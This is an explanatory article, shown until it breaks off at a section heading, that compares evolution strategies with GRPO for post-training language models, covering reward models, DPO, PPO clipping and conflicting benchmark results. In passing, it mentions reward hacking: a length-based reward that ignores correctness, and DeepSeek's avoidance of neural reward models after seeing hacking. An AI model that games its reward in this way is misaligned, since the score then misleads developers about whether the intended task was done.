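# Evolution strategies versus GRPO for post-training language models on reward and preference signals

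## Preference signals, GRPO and evolution strategies: how each method works

A language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and computes how probable each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) is. Developers first pretrain the network on a very large body of text, so that it learns to continue documents. They then post-train it to make it solve tasks or behave as they want. For much of post-training, there is no ideal answer for the model to imitate, so developers use a score called the reward. The model writes an answer, a program or a second network scores it, and a training algorithm adjusts the model's weights so that later answers earn higher rewards.

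Post-training on reward and preference signals usually relies on policy-gradient methods. These sample answers from the model and adjust its weights to make the better-scored answers more probable. They use backpropagation to calculate how a small change in each weight would change the network's output. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) is a popular policy-gradient method. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) attributes its popularity to its efficiency and to the success of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

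Since 2025, several research groups have tried evolution strategies (ES), a method that looks much cruder than GRPO and uses no backpropagation. ES makes copies of the model with random noise added to the weights, measures each copy's reward, and shifts the original weights in the directions of the successful copies. Experiments are needed to show whether ES can compete with GRPO and what the trade-offs are, but a good part of the disagreement over those experiments stems from how the two methods work and what kind of reward they use.

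### Where the reward comes from

The cleanest reward comes from a verifier, a program that checks whether an answer is correct. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes verifiers for mathematics and programming. For mathematics problems with a definite result, the model has to put its final answer in a box so that a program can find and check it. For programming problems, a compiler runs the code against test cases. DeepSeek used such checks wherever it could because a model has little room to exploit them. The literature often calls these scores verifiable rewards, according to the survey *Sailing by the Stars* (2025).

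A hand-written rule can score things other than correctness. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) added a format reward, for laying out the response as required, to the accuracy reward and weighted the two equally. *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (Qiu, Gan and colleagues, 2025) encouraged shorter answers by setting the reward to minus the difference in length between the model's answer and the shortest correct answer. If the shortest correct answer is "8" and the model writes 21 characters, the reward is −20, whether or not those characters are right. Omissions like this make reward hacking possible, where the measured reward rises in a way that defeats its purpose.

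Accuracy gains can be misread even when the verifier is sound. *Sailing by the Stars* also reports that random and incorrect rewards can improve some models as correct ones do, including Qwen2.5-Math, a mathematics model from Alibaba's Qwen family. A gain in accuracy on such a model is therefore weak evidence that it learned anything from the reward, and comparisons of ES with GRPO rely heavily on Qwen models.

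Many requests have no checkable answer. No program can mark a poem or a piece of advice, but people can usually say which of two attempts they like better. Their choice gives a preference pair: two answers to one prompt, one preferred and the other rejected. To get from pairs to a score, developers fit a reward model, which is typically a copy of the language model with a new last layer that outputs a single number. The link between the numbers and the choices is the Bradley-Terry formula, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, set out as part of the standard pipeline. If r(w) is the reward of answer w and r(l) that of answer l, then

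P(a rater prefers w to l) = exp(r(w)) / (exp(r(w)) + exp(r(l))) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(l) − r(w))).

Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 2 gives 88%. Training adjusts the reward model's weights to make the raters' choices as probable as possible, by minimizing −log P averaged over the pairs.

The formula uses only differences between rewards, so adding 5 to the reward of every answer to a given prompt would not change any probability. A reward-model score of 3.2 is therefore meaningful only relative to the score of another answer to the same prompt. This matters for GRPO and ES because both compare rewards with one another before using them.

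A reward model is also only an estimate, and it is accurate only on answers that resemble the ones it was fitted to. Preference training therefore usually maximizes the average reward minus a penalty, which is β times the KL divergence between the model in training and the starting model. KL divergence measures how far one model's output probabilities differ from another's, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Rafailov and colleagues say the penalty also preserves variety, because without it a model can collapse onto a single high-scoring answer. OpenAI's researchers followed this general approach in the InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). They fitted a reward model to comparisons between two outputs for the same input, then trained the language model to score highly on it.

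DeepSeek's team avoided neural reward models for reasoning tasks in *DeepSeek-R1* because they had seen reward hacking with such models in large training runs. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), the team added preference scores for helpfulness and safety only in a later phase, after rule-based training had made the model's reasoning solid. Both phases used GRPO.

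Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on preference pairs without a separate reward model. For any reward function, the model that best trades reward against the KL penalty gives each answer the starting model's probability times exp(reward/β), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. Rafailov and colleagues solved this formula for the reward, which shows that every model is the best possible one for some reward, namely β times the logarithm of (the model's probability for the answer ÷ the starting model's probability for it), plus a term that depends only on the prompt. When this reward is put into the Bradley-Terry formula, the prompt term cancels, so the probability P of each human choice depends only on the model being trained and the starting model. DPO can therefore minimise −log P directly by backpropagation. Each step makes the preferred answer more probable and the rejected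 one less so, with most weight on the pairs that the model currently ranks the wrong way round. DPO is simpler than GRPO because it needs no new answers during training, but it depends just as much on gradients.

### GRPO: compare answers, then backpropagate

Backpropagation cannot use a reward on a finished text directly, because the text is a series of discrete choices and a verifier's score jumps from 0 to 1. Policy-gradient methods instead differentiate the probability that the model assigned to the text. For each token, they compute the direction in weight space that would make the token more probable and multiply it by an advantage, which measures how much better the outcome was than expected. The update makes the token more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

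Judging whether an answer scored better or worse "than expected" requires a baseline, and GRPO obtains it differently from the method it is based on, proximal policy optimization (PPO). Schulman, Wolski and colleagues designed PPO for robot control and video games in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017). PPO users train a second network, the value model, to predict from each point onward how much reward is still to come. This is awkward for language models because the value model is usually about as large as the language model itself, and because the score arrives only at the last token, which makes an accurate prediction at every earlier token hard to learn. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced GRPO, gives both reasons for replacing the value model with a baseline computed from other answers to the same prompt, which requires much less computation.

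One update starts with a prompt, for which the model samples K answers at random according to its own probabilities. Each answer gets a reward. The advantage of an answer is its reward relative to the group:

A = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation.

Suppose K is 8 and a verifier gives two answers a reward of 1 for being correct and the other six a reward of 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), about 0.433. Each correct answer gets an advantage of 0.75/0.433, about +1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.25/0.433, about −0.58, so the advantages sum to zero. If only one of the eight were correct, its advantage would be +2.65 and that of each wrong answer −0.38, so a correct answer gets more weight when correct answers are rarer. If all eight are correct or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the group provides no training signal. *Reasoning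 Curriculum* uses DAPO, a variant of GRPO that discards such groups.

Subtracting the group mean also removes any constant that a reward model adds to the scores of all answers to a prompt. The Bradley-Terry model leaves that constant undetermined. *DeepSeekMath* points out that comparing answers within a group fits the way reward models learn.

Every token of an answer receives the answer's advantage. If a solution contains a mistaken step but still reaches the right number, the update makes the mistaken step more likely too. The researchers also tried a version in which a reward model scores each reasoning step and a token's advantage is the sum of the normalised scores from its own step onward. The comparisons with ES use the version with one score per answer.

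The advantage then goes into PPO's clipped objective, which GRPO keeps. Sampling answers is expensive, so one would like to take several gradient steps on each batch. After the first step, though, the model is no longer the model that wrote the answers. The algorithm therefore tracks, for each token, the ratio

ρ = (token's probability under the current model) / (its probability when the answer was sampled)

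and maximises, averaged over tokens and answers,

min( ρ·A, clip(ρ, 1 − c, 1 + c)·A ),

where clip forces ρ into the stated range and c is a small number such as 0.2. Take a token from one of the correct answers above, with A = 1.73. While ρ is below 1.2, raising the token's probability raises the objective. Beyond 1.2 the objective is flat and the push stops. For a token in a wrong answer the push downwards stops at 0.8. The minimum is there for the case where things have gone the wrong way. If a token from a wrong answer has become 25% more probable, the two candidates are 1.25 × (−0.58) = −0.725 and 1.2 × (−0.58) = −0.696; the minimum is the unclipped one, and the gradient goes on pushing the token down.

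Schulman and colleagues tested how much this matters on seven simulated robot tasks, using a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best result on each task scores 1. Clipping with c = 0.2 averaged 0.82. The best variant with a KL penalty instead of clipping averaged 0.74. With neither safeguard, the average fell to −0.39, worse than random. The networks were tiny, so the exact results may not carry over to language models. In the original GRPO run, clipping had no effect because the team took one gradient step per batch, so every ρ was exactly 1 when they computed the gradient.

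The last part of GRPO's objective is the KL penalty. In PPO for language models, practitioners instead subtract this penalty from the reward at each token. GRPO estimates it for each token as q − log q − 1, where q is the starting model's probability for the token divided by the current model's. The estimate is zero when the two probabilities are equal and positive otherwise. If the current model has doubled a token's probability, q is 0.5 and the estimate is about 0.19, which is then multiplied by β. Backpropagation through the whole objective gives a gradient for every weight, and an optimiser uses these gradients to update the weights.

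*DeepSeekMath* used 64 answers per question and β = 0.04, and a learned reward model supplied the scores. The 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and from 46.8% to 51.7% on the harder competition problems of MATH. Some later papers omit the KL penalty. *Reasoning Curriculum* dropped it to encourage exploration, and *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) also leaves it out. In *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026) switched it off so that neither GRPO nor ES would have an explicit constraint on drift. "GRPO" in a table of results can therefore mean several algorithms, and if the table measures how far a model has drifted, the first thing to check is whether the penalty was on.

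### Evolution strategies: perturb, score, average

ES requires much less than GRPO, because it only needs a way to compute a reward for a given set of weights. The reward can come from a verifier, a reward model or a committee of judges, and nothing between the weights and the reward has to be differentiable.

The version that Qiu and colleagues apply to language models is close to the textbook one. Write θ for the full list of the model's weights, billions of numbers. Draw N noise vectors ε₁ to ε_N, each with one random number per weight from a standard normal distribution. Build N perturbed models, the n-th with weights θ + σεₙ, where the noise scale σ is small. Let each perturbed model answer the training prompts, and record its average reward Rₙ. Convert the rewards into z-scores, Zₙ = (Rₙ − mean) / standard deviation, taken over the N perturbed models. Then update:

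θ ← θ + α · (1/N) · Σ Zₙεₙ.

Here α is the learning rate. The perturbed models have then served their purpose, and the next round starts from the new θ.

Suppose N is 4, the noise added to one weight was −1, 0.5, −0.5 and 1, and the four perturbed models earned rewards of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. The mean reward is 0.5 and the standard deviation is about 0.224, so the z-scores are −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. Multiplying each z-score by its noise gives 1.34, −0.22, −0.22 and 1.34. These average 0.56, so the weight increases by about 0.56α. It increases because the model with the lowest reward had this weight lowered and the model with the highest reward had it raised, and their combined contribution is larger than that of the middle two models, which points the other way.

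That step is not very reliable on its own. Even if the weight had no effect on the reward, chance correlation between four noise values and four z-scores would produce a typical step of α/√4, or 0.5α. With N = 30, the chance component shrinks to about 0.18α, but it never disappears, and it affects every weight in the model, whether or not that weight influences the reward. The useful movement comes from adding up weak correlations over many weights and rounds.

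A line of algebra shows that the faint correlations point the right way on average. For small noise, the reward of a perturbed model is roughly R(θ) + σ(g·ε), where g is the gradient of the reward and g·ε measures how far the noise lies along it. If we multiply by ε and average over all possible noise, the first term vanishes, because noise averages to zero, and the second becomes σg. The expected update therefore follows the gradient, even though ES never computes it. When the reward jumps, g does not exist, but *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning* (Salimans, Ho and colleagues, 2017) gives an exact result that covers this case. ES follows the gradient of a blurred reward, which is the average reward over a Gaussian cloud of models centred on θ. Although each model either solves a problem or fails it, the share of the cloud that solves it changes smoothly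 as the centre moves.

The textbook formula also multiplies the sum by 1/σ, which Qiu and colleagues absorb into α. For a set of arithmetic puzzles, they used N = 30, σ = 0.001 and α = 0.0005. With those values, the weight in the worked example would have changed by up to 0.001 in each perturbed model and by 0.00028 in the update.

Storing the noise for a large model would take too much memory. For a model with 7 billion weights at two bytes each, one noise vector takes 14 gigabytes and thirty take 420. The program instead stores thirty seeds, each a single integer, and regenerates the noise when needed, since the same seed always produces the same random sequence. It also perturbs the model in place, adding the noise to the existing weights layer by layer. After running the prompts, it resets the generator to the same seed and subtracts the noise. This needs extra memory for only one layer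 at a time. The final update regenerates the noise in the same way, seed by seed and layer by layer. Since the perturbed models do not depend on one another, any number of processors can evaluate them at once, and the machines exchange only seeds and rewards.

As a shortcut, the code restarts the random number generator for every layer. This makes the noise in different layers partly the same, even though the method assumes it is independent. Qiu and colleagues checked this in preliminary experiments and found no significant difference in performance.

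The perturbed models also decode greedily, taking the most probable token at each position. Each model therefore gives the same answers every time, so any difference in reward between two models comes from their weights. Sampling would add random differences in reward and make the z-scores noisier.

Qiu and colleagues deliberately kept their implementation simple. They left out two techniques that Salimans and colleagues had used. The first evaluates noise in mirrored pairs, ε and −ε, which cancels some of the random variation, and the second replaces rewards with their ranks so that one outlier can't dominate an update. They also did without Adam, the optimiser used in most neural-network training. They wanted to see what plain ES can do, so their results are probably not the best that ES could achieve.

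### Noise in the tokens or noise in the weights

Salimans and colleagues described policy-gradient methods and evolution strategies (ES) as two ways of handling the same difficulty, and their description also fits language models well. The reward is a jagged function of the weights, so estimating a gradient requires adding randomness and averaging the results. Policy-gradient methods add the randomness to the actions, which here are tokens, by sampling many answers from one model. ES adds noise to the parameters, producing many models that each give one answer per prompt.

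GRPO and ES differ in how they use rewards to adjust the weights. In its common form, GRPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage, so it doesn't identify which tokens earned the reward. Backpropagation then computes the exact direction, across all the weights, that would make those tokens more or less probable. ES doesn't compute this direction. It adjusts each weight using only the correlation between the noise added to that weight and the scores of N perturbed models, so the whole update is a weighted sum of N random vectors. With thirty perturbed models, a step through a space of billions of dimensions combines just thirty random directions. Qiu and colleagues nonetheless found thirty sufficient, a surprising result that needs its own explanation.

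One argument for ES is that the variance of its gradient estimate does not depend on the number of actions, because ES draws its noise once, before the first action. The policy-gradient estimate sums one random term per action, so its variance grows almost in proportion to the number of actions, at least when no single action has much influence on the outcome. Salimans and colleagues concluded that ES is attractive when episodes are long, actions have lasting effects and good value estimates are missing. A reasoning answer of several thousand tokens, scored once at the end, fits that description closely.

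One argument against evolution strategies is that the number of steps a random search needs generally grows with the number of weights. Qiu and colleagues cite a 2019 analysis by Vemula and others, which found that the complexity of exploring in parameter space grows with the square of the number of parameters, while the complexity of exploring in action space grows with the square of the action dimension and the fourth power of the episode length. Language models have enormous numbers of weights and produce long answers, so both kinds of exploration look difficult in theory. However, Salimans and colleagues had already noted that the difficulty of searching in weight space depends on how many directions matter for the task, which can be far fewer than the number of weights. For example, duplicating every input of a regression model doubles its parameters without making the problem harder.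 We can't tell from the formulas whether post-training also has few directions that matter.

Two further differences follow from the equations, though the papers barely discuss them. First, GRPO normalises rewards within each prompt, whereas ES averages rewards over the whole batch before applying the z-score. If a reward model's scores spread widely on some prompts and narrowly on others, GRPO puts them on a common scale, but in ES the widely spread prompts dominate the update. (Adding a constant to all the rewards for a prompt affects neither method's update, provided that all perturbed models answer the same prompts.) Second, GRPO raises the expected reward of answers sampled from one model, whereas ES with greedy decoding raises the reward of the single most likely continuation, averaged over a neighbourhood of models. The ES objective therefore does not directly reward or penalise variety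 in the answers sampled from the final model.

### From small control networks to language models

Ingo Rechenberg and Hans-Paul Schwefel developed evolution strategies at the Technical University of Berlin in the mid-1960s and published books on them in the 1970s. The best-known descendant, CMA-ES, also learns the shape of the noise, as a covariance matrix with an entry for every pair of parameters. This works very well for problems of low to medium dimension but is unworkable for a large network.

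Salimans and colleagues at OpenAI revived the plain version in 2017 for simulated robots and Atari games. They used shared random seeds so that processors had to exchange only scalar rewards, ran up to 1,440 workers in parallel, and trained a simulated humanoid to walk in under ten minutes. On Atari, an hour of ES used about as much computation as a published one-day run of A3C, a policy-gradient method, and did better on 23 games and worse on 28. ES needed three to ten times as much experience to match A3C's final performance. It was also unreliable until they changed the network architecture, because random noise in an untrained Atari network tended to produce a player that pressed the same button whatever was on the screen, which left the search with no useful behavior to select.

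According to Qiu and colleagues, the networks in this line of work rarely exceeded a few million parameters, with populations of 10,000 or more. When researchers turned to language models, they mostly optimized only a small number of parameters. One group applied CMA-ES to 325 parameters in a model's last layer. Another applied it to at most 1,600 parameters of low-rank adapters (LoRA), which are small matrices added to a model and trained while its original weights stay fixed.

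*Fine-Tuning Language Models with Just Forward Passes* (Malladi, Gao and colleagues, 2023) trained models with up to 66 billion parameters without backpropagation. Its method, MeZO, draws one noise vector z, measures the loss at θ + εz and θ − εz, where ε sets the size of the perturbation, and moves the weights along z in proportion to the difference. This is in effect an evolution strategy (ES) with a population of one mirrored pair. MeZO also regenerates its noise from a seed, so training takes no more memory than running the model. On OPT-13B, an open model with 13 billion parameters, MeZO and its variants came within 1% of ordinary fine-tuning, or beat it, on 7 of 11 tasks. MeZO took 20,000 steps against 625 for ordinary fine-tuning, although each step used far fewer computing resources. *FZOO* (2025) later reported that MeZO usually needs tens of times more steps than ordinary fine-tuning.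 It reduced this gap by using batches of one-sided perturbations and scaling the step size by the standard deviation of their losses, which makes its update quite close to the z-scored update of ES.

Most of the MeZO experiments minimised a smooth loss on labelled examples, which backpropagation could also have done. A smaller test by Malladi and colleagues is more relevant to post-training on rewards, because MeZO maximised accuracy itself, which has no usable gradient. The test used RoBERTa-large, a 350-million-parameter model. On a sentiment task, accuracy rose from 79.0% to 92.7%, compared with 93.3% when MeZO minimised the smooth loss. On TREC, where the model sorts questions into types, accuracy rose from 32.0% to 68.6%, compared with 94.3% with the smooth loss. Training on accuracy alone therefore worked on both tasks, but on TREC it did much worse than training on the smooth loss.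 The researchers named human preferences as a natural next target but did not test them.

In 2025 Qiu and colleagues used population-based ES to train all the weights of Qwen and Llama models on a reward. Most of the models had between 0.5 and 8 billion parameters. They call it the first successful application of ES to full-parameter fine-tuning at the billion-parameter scale. The claim is fair for ES in the narrow sense, but MeZO had already searched spaces of that size without gradients. Their work was new in using a reward on whole generated answers, as GRPO does, and in comparing ES directly with GRPO and PPO. Hoy and colleagues recount that other groups used ES with low-rank parameterisations for alignment in the same year. In their slides for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Qiu and colleagues listed as the main surprise that ES works with billions of parameters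 at all, and that a population of 30 is enough.

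## Arithmetic puzzles and mathematics: which method scores higher

Most direct comparisons of ES with GRPO include a puzzle called Countdown. The model must reach a target number by combining a few given numbers with addition, subtraction, multiplication or division, using each number once. For example, it can make 950 from 100, 50, 6 and 3 with 100 × (6 + 3) + 50. A few lines of code can check the answer, and the reward comes only at the end. Small models rarely solve the puzzle before training, which leaves plenty of room for improvement.

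### Opposite results on Countdown

In the ICML 2026 revision of their paper, Qiu and colleagues trained seven models with 0.5 to 8 billion weights on 200 Countdown puzzles and tested them on 2,000 others. They used the same ES settings for every model, running 500 iterations with 30 perturbed models each. If each perturbed model answers all 200 puzzles, that comes to 3 million scored answers per run, and they stopped the policy-gradient runs after the same number. They ran GRPO with two code bases, the small GRPO-Zero and the larger training library VERL. With VERL they also ran Dr. GRPO, a variant that does not divide the advantage by the group's standard deviation. They used no KL penalty for Dr. GRPO in this experiment.

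Accuracy on the Countdown test puzzles, in %:

| Model | Before training | GRPO (GRPO-Zero, 30 answers per prompt) | GRPO (VERL) | Dr. GRPO (VERL) | ES |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.1 | 0.5 | 13.0 | 13.5 | 14.4 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.7 | 14.8 | 27.8 | 31.0 | 37.3 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 10.0 | 32.5 | 37.8 | 43.8 | 60.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 31.2 | 52.8 | 57.0 | 57.5 | 66.8 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.4 | 13.0 | 14.9 | 13.9 | 16.8 |
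| Llama-3.2-3B | 3.2 | 38.8 | 42.5 | 47.8 | 51.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.1 | 51.3 | 46.9 | 50.2 | 61.2 |

ES scored highest on all seven models. Its lead over the best policy-gradient run ranged from 0.9 points on the smallest Qwen model to 16.7 on Qwen2.5-3B. The researchers also ran PPO, but it was never the best baseline. With 2,000 test puzzles, random variation in which puzzles are included shifts each score by about a point, so the leads on the two smallest models could be noise. The leads on four of the other models are 6 points or more, which is too large to be explained by this variation.

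GRPO's scores vary widely between implementations, which complicates the comparison with ES. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, GRPO reached 14.8% with one code base and 27.8% with the other. That 13-point gap is twice the lead of ES over Dr. GRPO on the same model. On Qwen2.5-0.5B, one implementation learned almost nothing and the other reached 13%, while on Llama-3.1-8B the order of the two reversed. Such large differences make it important to know how carefully the better code was tuned, but the paper is a little inconsistent about this. Its main text describes a separate hyperparameter search for each policy-gradient run. According to the appendix, the search covered only PPO and the GRPO-Zero runs, with four combinations of KL strength and learning rate. The VERL runs, which supplied the strongest baseline on six of the seven models, used the library's default settings for mathematics.

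Abdi, Gupta and colleagues reported the opposite ranking in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (January 2026). They ran ES with Qiu and colleagues' code and GRPO with VERL, training two small models on 200 examples from each of Countdown, GSM8K, MATH and OlympiadBench. GRPO sampled 30 answers per prompt to match the 30 perturbed models in ES.

Peak validation accuracy, in %:

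| Task | Qwen2.5-1.5B, ES | Qwen2.5-1.5B, GRPO | Llama-3.2-1B, ES | Llama-3.2-1B, GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 53.0 | 56.4 | 15.2 | 37.6 |
| GSM8K | 77.4 | 80.4 | 55.2 | 53.8 |
| MATH | 59.1 | 63.2 | 32.2 | 35.6 |
| OlympiadBench | 15.2 | 18.2 | 5.6 | 5.9 |

GRPO scored higher than ES in seven of the eight comparisons. Most margins were small, between 3 and about 4 points on Qwen and less on two of the Llama tasks. Abdi and colleagues describe ES as within 3 to 4 points of GRPO for both models, which is fair except for Countdown on Llama, where GRPO led by 22.4 points.

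The two papers trained two of the same models on the same puzzle, so we can compare their results for each method. On Llama-3.2-1B, ES scored close to the same in both papers, 16.8% in one and 15.2% in the other, while GRPO, from the same library, scored 14.9% in one and 37.6% in the other. The dispute on this model is therefore about how good GRPO is. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, both methods scored much higher in the second paper, with ES rising from 37.3% to 53.0% and GRPO from 27.8% to 56.4%.

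Abdi and colleagues report the best validation score in each run, whereas Qiu and colleagues report the test score at the end of training. Using the best score inflates the results of both methods, especially the one whose scores fluctuate more during training. This might add a few points, but is very unlikely to add twenty.

### What could explain the conflict

Abdi and colleagues suggest differences in GRPO implementation, hyperparameters and evaluation protocol as possible explanations, but do not examine them further. Comparing the papers can narrow down some of these.

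Both VERL set-ups for GRPO used a KL penalty of 0.001, but other settings differed. Qiu and colleagues used 8 answers per prompt, a global batch of 1,024 and a learning rate of 10⁻⁶. Abdi and colleagues used 30 answers per prompt and split each batch of 200 examples into mini-batches of 32, so each batch gave several updates. The number of answers probably doesn't explain the difference in results, because when Qiu and colleagues ran GRPO-Zero with groups of 8 and of 30, the scores differed by at most 1.6 points on each of the seven models. The learning rate and the number of updates per batch are more likely explanations. Hoy and colleagues, using another model, tried four GRPO learning rates between 10⁻⁶ and 3 × 10⁻⁵ and chose 10⁻⁵, ten times the VERL default that Qiu and colleagues used. The appendix of Abdi and colleagues doesn't give a learning rate for GRPO, though their code is public.

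None of these papers runs both VERL configurations on Llama-3.2-1B with the same prompts and the same test. Until someone does, it seems most likely that the default settings undertrained GRPO on Llama, and that the first paper's Countdown results overstate the advantage of ES by an unknown amount.

Prompt format also affects scores. Instruction-tuned models learn to expect a chat template, which uses markers to show where the user's message starts and ends. Abdi and colleagues added Qwen's template to the original task prompts and also stored the weights in fp16 instead of bf16, another 16-bit number format. They found that the template improved ES on Countdown with Qwen2.5-1.5B and made virtually no difference elsewhere, and that fp16 helped on certain tasks, but they do not report the two effects separately. Together, the two changes are the most plausible explanation for the rise of ES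 from 37.3% to 53.0%. The rise is more than twice ES's lead over Dr. GRPO on that model.

The number format may matter to ES in particular because its updates can be as small as the gaps between bf16 values. With α = 0.0005 and 30 perturbed models, one update typically changes a weight by about 0.0001. For a weight of 0.02, neighbouring bf16 values are also about 0.0001 apart, so rounding can erase the change or double it. In fp16 the gap is eight times smaller. None of these papers tests this explanation, but if it is correct, some ES runs lost part of their signal to rounding.

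Answer formats also make the scores harder to compare. The Countdown prompt tells the model to put its reasoning and its final equation between particular tags, and a checker that looks for the equation only there will miss one written anywhere else. Before training, one model scores 0.7% on Countdown but 74% on GSM8K, which suggests that formatting, and not only arithmetic, is holding it back. With every method, part of what the model learns on this task is probably where to put the answer.

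#### Training length and random seeds

In April 2026, Hoy and colleagues compared ES and GRPO on a newer model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct. They tuned both methods, trying three noise scales for ES and four learning rates for GRPO. The four tasks, each with 200 training examples, were Countdown, MATH, multiple-choice chemistry questions, and BoolQ, which asks yes-or-no questions about a passage of text.

Accuracy after training on one task, in %:

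| Training | Countdown | MATH | Chemistry | BoolQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.5 | 61.8 | 63.4 | 83.7 |
| GRPO | 74.5 | 68.8 | 74.9 | 86.6 |
| ES, 100 iterations | 75.1 | 72.4 | 68.1 | 87.2 |
| ES, 300 iterations | 78.6 | 74.0 | 76.5 | 88.1 |

ES led on three of the four tasks after 100 iterations and on all four after 300. On chemistry, it trailed by 6.8 points after 100 iterations and led by 1.6 after 300. The length of the ES run can therefore determine which method scores higher, and it is one of the few explanations for the conflicting results that any of the papers tests directly. It does not explain the conflict on Countdown, because Abdi and colleagues trained ES on that puzzle well past the point where its accuracy levelled off, at about 200 iterations.

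The comparison may have been unfair to GRPO. Hoy and colleagues estimate that ES at 300 iterations used about eleven times as much computation as GRPO, which ran for 80 steps per task. They observe that both methods had converged without overfitting, which is some evidence that GRPO had trained for long enough. But their GRPO learning rate also fell linearly over the run, which flattens a training curve whether or not the model could still improve. GRPO might have scored higher with a longer schedule.

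Some of these differences may also be due to chance. The paper repeats a related experiment with three random seeds, training the model on the four tasks one after another with 100 ES iterations each. The first stage is ordinary Countdown training, so its scores can stand in for repeated single-task runs. ES averaged 74.5% with a standard deviation of 0.7, and GRPO averaged 69.2% with a standard deviation of 4.9. If a single GRPO run can easily land 5 points from its average, many of the margins above are weak evidence on their own, including the 3.4 points by which GRPO beat ES on Qwen2.5-1.5B and the 6.3 points by which ES beat Dr. GRPO on the same model. Neither Qiu and colleagues nor Abdi and colleagues report the spread over seeds for these scores.

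Some of GRPO's apparent instability is measurement error, which is a reason for caution in concluding that ES is the steadier method. In the same appendix, the model's MATH score before any training is 61.4% in the ES experiments, with a standard deviation of 0.35, and 66.2% in the GRPO experiments, with a standard deviation of 4.0. These numbers should have been almost identical, because the untrained model was the same and the stated protocol uses greedy decoding throughout. Something in the evaluation of the GRPO runs must have varied from one run to the next. I see no way to work out from the published figures how much of the instability this explains.

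In a single-seed repeat on Llama-3.2-3B, ES and GRPO scored about the same on Countdown, at 37.4% and 37.8%. Qiu and colleagues had run ES for five times as many iterations on that model and reported 51.6% for ES and 47.8% for their best baseline.

The choice of decoding at test time may also affect which method scores higher, though none of the papers discusses this. Hoy and colleagues test with greedy decoding, which ES also uses in training, whereas GRPO trains on sampled answers. Testing on one sampled answer per question might favour GRPO. Scoring the same checkpoints both ways would show whether it does, and would take little compute.

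### School mathematics with a full training set

All the results so far come from training on 200 examples per task. Sun, Dang and colleagues (2026) criticise this design in *ESSAM* because 200 training and 2,000 test examples is not a standard split, and because Qiu and colleagues used all 200 examples at every step, whereas ordinary fine-tuning shuffles a larger set and works through it in small batches. Sun, Dang and colleagues trained the same seven models on GSM8K in the ordinary way and tuned each algorithm.

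Even with the larger training set, plain ES scored below both PPO and GRPO on all seven models. Average accuracy was 70.14% before training, 75.97% after plain ES, 77.72% after PPO and 78.34% after GRPO. Plain ES trailed GRPO by 0.7 points on Qwen2.5-3B, the smallest gap, and by 5.1 points on Llama-3.2-1B, the largest. Abdi and colleagues also found GRPO ahead on GSM8K with Qwen2.5-1.5B, but they found ES ahead with Llama-3.2-1B, the one comparison it won. The difference on Llama-3.2-1B again comes mainly from GRPO, which scored 53.8% in their paper and 62.3% in this one, while ES scored 55.2% and 57.2%.

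GSM8K is fairly easy for the larger models. Qwen2.5-7B solved 90.5% of the problems before training, and the best method added 2.5 points. Most of the evidence on how the methods compare comes from the small models, where ES lagged most.

Sun and colleagues think that ES tends to settle on sharp peaks, where the training reward is high but falls quickly if the weights change a little, and that such solutions do worse on new problems. Their method, ESSAM, borrows from sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), a gradient-training technique for finding weights that still do well when changed slightly. Each ESSAM update has two stages.

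In the first stage the program scores N perturbed models and combines the noise with the z-scores, as plain ES does. Instead of following the resulting direction, it takes a step the opposite way, to a nearby point θ′ where the reward should be lower:

θ′ = θ − (ρ/σ) · (1/N) · Σ Zₙεₙ,

where ρ sets the size of the step. In the second stage it draws N new noise vectors ε′ₙ, scores the perturbed models around θ′ and computes their z-scores Z′ₙ. It then returns to the original weights and applies the direction that it found at θ′:

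θ ← θ + α · (1/N) · Σ Z′ₙε′ₙ.

The update therefore uses the gradient at a nearby point chosen to be worse. Original SAM divides the gradient by its length so that the backward step always has the same size. ESSAM divides by the standard deviation of the rewards instead. Sun and colleagues show that, for small noise, the average squared length of the ES gradient estimate is a constant multiple of the average variance of the rewards, and they argue from this that the two scalings are equivalent.

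ESSAM averaged 78.27%, compared with 78.34% for GRPO and 77.72% for PPO. It beat PPO on all seven models. It beat GRPO on two models and trailed it on five, but the gap was never larger than 0.53 points, so ESSAM and GRPO are practically tied.

It is harder to say whether flatness is what helped, because ESSAM also scores twice as many perturbed models per update as plain ES with the same N, and an accuracy table cannot separate the two effects. The diagnosis also conflicts with Qiu and colleagues' argument that ES already favours flat regions because it maximises the average reward over a cloud of models rather than the reward of one model. Both could be partly right. With σ = 0.001 the cloud is small, so a peak can be broad enough to contain the cloud but still too narrow to generalise well.

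A later study, *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (Ba, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), compared the two methods with matched computation. It trained two Qwen2.5 models and Llama-3.2-3B for two passes through GSM8K, with 32 perturbed models for ES and 8 answers per prompt for GRPO. Both methods improved the average accuracy of a single answer on the study's tests, and GRPO improved it more. ES did better when the scoring counted several sampled answers per question. *Beyond the Best Guess* (2026) also uses this kind of measure to compare ES with released policy-gradient models.

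### Competition mathematics and longer reasoning

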